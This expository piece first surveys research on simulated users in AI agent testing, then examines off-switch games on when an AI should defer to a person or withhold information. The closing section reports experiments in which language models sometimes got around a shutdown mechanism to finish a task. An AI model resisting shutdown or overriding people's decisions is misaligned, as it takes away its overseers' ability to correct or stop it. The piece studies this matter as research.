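Developers also use language models to simulate users when training and testing assistants, just as models of human players are used in Overcooked and Hanabi. An assistant trained this way may learn to rely on habits that real users don't have.

The most direct comparison of simulated users with people used τ-bench, which tests an AI agent on customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

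Most of the simulated users were easier customers than real people, because they gave all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. On an overall index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76, while groups of people compared with each other scored about 93. Four models specially trained to simulate users or behave like people scored lower than the best general-purpose ones. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 71 to 65.

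The people in this study were paid to play customers from a script and had no flights of their own to lose, so real customers might differ from the simulators even more.

A simulated user may also rate the assistant afterwards, taking the place of the human raters in RLHF. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, but rated its task completion slightly lower. τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, was no closer to people's opinions. People judged the agent successful in about 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. An agent trained to pass the check would therefore learn different things from one trained to please customers. The check wasn't necessarily wrong each time, because some customers may have overlooked a real mistake.

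*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. The simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the language model that played the user shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer who tests only with simulations may miss problems that affect those speakers most.

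In negotiations, language models can be too stubborn rather than too cooperative. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate a regulation over 15 turns, after which an authority would settle any open issues. The agents failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. Turning on the models' reasoning made one family's moves more varied and led its agents to soften their positions, but they still never reached a deal. When agents kept structured notes on the concessions each side had made, one model family reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs. Real negotiations of this type in the United States reach full consensus about a third of the time, but this is only a rough comparison because Andric had no human players for these invented cases.

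Simple programs that followed textbook concession rules reached agreement in most runs under the same conditions. A simple model of bounded rationality can therefore avoid a failure that occurs in a far more capable language model. Raising the language models' temperature, which makes their choice of words more random, did not fix the problem. Unlike the noise in quantal response, this randomness doesn't depend on payoffs.

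Developers will probably keep using simulated users, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full test with simulated users and repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, to check whether the same agent still performs best.

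## How does assumed rationality affect whether an AI defers and informs?

An AI designed to maximise a person's payoff should let them overrule it only if they are likely to choose well. Whether it defers therefore depends on how rational it assumes they are, and the same assumption can affect how much it tells them. Most results on both questions are mathematical and concern games far simpler than any real use of AI.

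### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that is considering a single action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Switching off is worth 0.

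If π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action worth U go ahead, the robot gains this much by deferring:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average payoff from waiting for the person's decision, and the second is the better of acting and switching off. When acting looks better than switching off, the formula becomes

Δ = E[−U (1 − π(U))]

Δ is the harm the person prevents by stopping bad actions, minus the benefit they lose by stopping good ones. A perfectly rational person never stops a good action, so Δ can't be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan gains by asking such a person.

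The result depends on the person's choice being linked to U. The robot would gain nothing by waiting for a lightning strike that was as likely to switch it off during a good action as during a bad one. A robot that is certain of U also has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

### How good a judge does the person have to be?

Suppose an assistant has found a flight. Booking it is worth 4 to the user with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25, so booking without asking is worth 2 on average. If the user judges correctly with probability p, deferring is worth

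0.75 × 4 × p − 0.25 × 4 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

A logit judge with precision λ approves a good flight with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4λ)) and rejects a bad one equally often.

| User | Chance of judging correctly | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Random (λ = 0) | 50% | 1.00 |
| λ = 0.25 | 73% | 1.92 |
| λ = 0.5 | 88% | 2.52 |
| Perfect | 100% | 3.00 |

Deferring is better than booking when p is above 75%, meaning λ is above about 0.275. This threshold equals the assistant's own confidence that the flight is good because the possible gain and loss are the same size. If the assistant were 95% sure, it should defer only to a user who is right more than 95% of the time, which requires a λ above 0.74.

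Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar rule for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost to corrections if they were random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person's decisions depend more on U. In their example, the first term is too small when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

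The logit rule also makes deference depend on the stakes. If the flight were worth 1 or −1 instead of 4 or −4, a user with λ = 0.5 would judge correctly only 62% of the time, so the assistant should book without asking. But some high-stakes decisions, such as choosing between medical treatments, are hard to judge however much care people take. In those cases, the rule could make an assistant trust people too much.

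### Misjudging the judge

An assistant that underestimates a user's rationality overrides good judgement. If it assumes a precision of 0.25 when the true value is 0.5, it books without asking and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have got 2.52. If it overestimates the user's rationality, assuming 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, it defers to the user's mistakes and gets 1.39 on average instead of the 2.52 it expected.

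These losses are similar in size if the assistant is right about the flight. Suppose instead that the flight has only a 25% chance of being good. Booking without asking then loses 2 on average, while deferring even to the λ = 0.25 user loses only about 0.08. Underrating people is therefore more dangerous when the assistant is also overconfident, because it skips the question that would have caught its mistake. The two errors can also have the same cause. An assistant that misunderstands the situation, as with the tea drinker, may think the person is careless and stop asking when it most needs to.

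A designer can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to defer, but uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that when a person gives a series of orders, the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person sometimes errs, the robot learns from the orders what they want and eventually disobeys the ones that look like mistakes.

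This optimal robot is sensitive to a wrong assumption about the person's precision, but Milli and colleagues found that a simpler robot is not. The simpler one acts on the single goal that makes the orders most probable. A wrong precision changes only the scale of the rewards it infers, so the same action still looks best. It is also at least as likely to follow the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the goal. However, if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it disobeys too often and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience while models of humans remain unreliable.

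### People who make one kind of mistake

A single precision can't describe someone who is too cautious or too trusting. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow any pattern of errors and any belief about U. They show that the robot needs only five numbers to decide whether to defer: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the person judges correctly when it is good and when it isn't.

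In the flight example, deferring is worth 2.05 with a cautious user who approves 70% of good flights and rejects 95% of bad ones. It is worth more, 2.55, with a trusting user who approves 95% of good flights and rejects 70% of bad ones, because most of the flights are good. With a user who approves everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as not asking, yet an assistant that measured only how often its user agreed with it might rate this user highly.

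Wängberg and colleagues treat an irrational person as a rational one who, with some probability, has the opposite preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive, because people who make mistakes aren't trying to get the worse outcome. This objection doesn't change the calculation, since with two options every mistake is a choice of the worse one. Their other criticism, that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns anything from the person, is stronger, because an assistant would normally have seen some of the person's choices before it had to decide whether to ask.

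In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the person first tells the AI which option they prefer in each of several pairs, such as two risottos with different amounts of butter. The AI estimates the person's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or ask. The researchers tried two models of limited rationality. In one, the person misjudges each option by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, which is close to the logit rule. In the other, the person can't tell two options apart when their values are too similar. With both models, the AI had to be uncertain about the person's tastes to always remain willing to defer, but this uncertainty alone wasn't enough.

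They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred. The three made similar decisions, even though some used much cruder approximations.

Asking may also burden the user. In the flight example, deferring to a user who judges perfectly is worth 1 more than booking, so the assistant should ask only if the burden of the interruption is less than 1. For a user with λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.52.

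### Choices that only look irrational

Someone may find a seaside holiday better in one way and a mountain holiday better in another, with no settled view about which advantage matters more. If an AI makes them choose, they may pick the sea today and the mountains tomorrow. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved that such a person looks irrational to an AI that assumes a single scale of value.

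This could lead the assistant to stop asking. Suppose a user couldn't compare the options in half of their past choices and picked at random, while the other half were easy and they always chose correctly. Any single scale will match about 75% of those choices. If the assistant takes 75% as the user's accuracy, it will see no benefit in asking about the flight, even if that is an easy choice the user would certainly get right. The remedy is to let people answer that they can't choose, and to have the assistant learn several scales of value instead of one. Developers who train chatbots on forced choices between two answers don't record when people can't choose.

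The same paper proposes that an instruction to shut down should outweigh any amount of success at any task. An AI built this way would obey however irrational it thought the person was. That protects people from an AI with a bad model of humans, but it would also let the toddler stop the car. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI instead learns from rewards over many steps when to ask and when to act alone.

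### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person can be the wrong one to ask if they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether their operating system is the old or new version, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

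| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new system, which earns 1 on average. If the AI runs the old code without asking and asks about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI therefore sometimes bypasses a user who makes no mistakes. If it could tell the user which code it had, it could always ask, and the average would be 2.

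Garber and colleagues found cases in which the best AI policy defers less often when the user is better informed.

### Can less information help?

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when an assistant that shares a person's goals would show them less than it could. One reason is to communicate something the assistant knows. An assistant that can't speak might hide incompatible programs from a list so that the user picks one that works. It doesn't need to do this if it can say which programs are compatible. Another reason is that the user is noisily rational, and this applies even when the full information would tell the user everything the assistant knows.

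In their example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better setting. With the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7.

At λ = 1, a user with the summary picks the wrong setting 1.8% of the time. A user with the full page almost never picks the wrong one when the better setting is worth 7, but does so 27% of the time when it is worth 1. The average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the full page. The summary helps because it doesn't show the user when the choice matters little.

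The advantage depends on the precision:

| λ | Full page | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The full page is better when λ is below about 0.77, because a very noisy user needs to know when 7 points are at stake. Above that, the summary is better, but its advantage shrinks toward zero as the user approaches perfect rationality. Emmons and colleagues proved that both patterns hold generally when the extra information never changes which option is best. If the information can change the best option, a sufficiently rational person does better with it.

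An assistant that overestimates its user's rationality can therefore withhold information they need. If it assumes λ = 1 when the true value is 0.5, it shows the summary and leaves the user 0.19 worse off on average.

In another simulation by Emmons and colleagues, the assistant was more likely to withhold too much by underrating the user's rationality than by overrating it. The user chose among five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four, in effect making the choice itself. The pattern differs from the two-setting example because hiding a product prevents the user from choosing it by mistake, whereas the summary leaves both settings available.

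### Does the incentive survive a different human model?

The case for the summary depends on the user making fewer errors as the gap in value grows. If the user picks the wrong setting 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the user averages 3.6 with either page. Exact level-k and cognitive hierarchy players above level 0 always pick the better setting, so they get 4 with either page.

The case can fail even if the logit formula predicts the user's choices perfectly. In Ortega and Braun's derivation, people choose noisily because careful thought takes effort. Someone who reads that only 1 point is at stake may make more mistakes because they have sensibly decided not to think hard. If the assistant subtracts the effort of thinking from the payoff, the full page is worth 3.46 at λ = 1 and the summary 3.33. The full page can never be worse on this measure, because a user who has it could still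 choose as they would have with the summary. An assistant that counts only the payoff would hide information to make people think harder than the decision warrants.

Some work on limited attention supports the same conclusion. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) cites a result by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt for a simple model with two possible situations and two options, in which gathering information takes effort. In this model, a machine's prediction never makes people's decisions worse on average.

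None of these models includes the time a person needs to read a long page or the chance that they will misunderstand it, which are the obvious reasons to offer a summary. An assistant can account for both without withholding anything by showing the summary first and linking to the full page. Emmons and colleagues leave other human models and experiments with people to future work.

### Tests on language models

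Experiments on real systems have studied shutdown more than the reasoning in these games. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. Because this comparison does not address how well the person chooses, it neither supports nor contradicts the off-switch game.

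*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used a game in which a model picks a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points. Picking 3 also leads to a period of human oversight in one version and a shutdown in another, and the prompt includes the length of the oversight or shutdown. This design can measure whether a model gives up points to avoid oversight. To test the off-switch game, researchers would need to vary how often the person is right and check whether the model defers more to people with better judgement.
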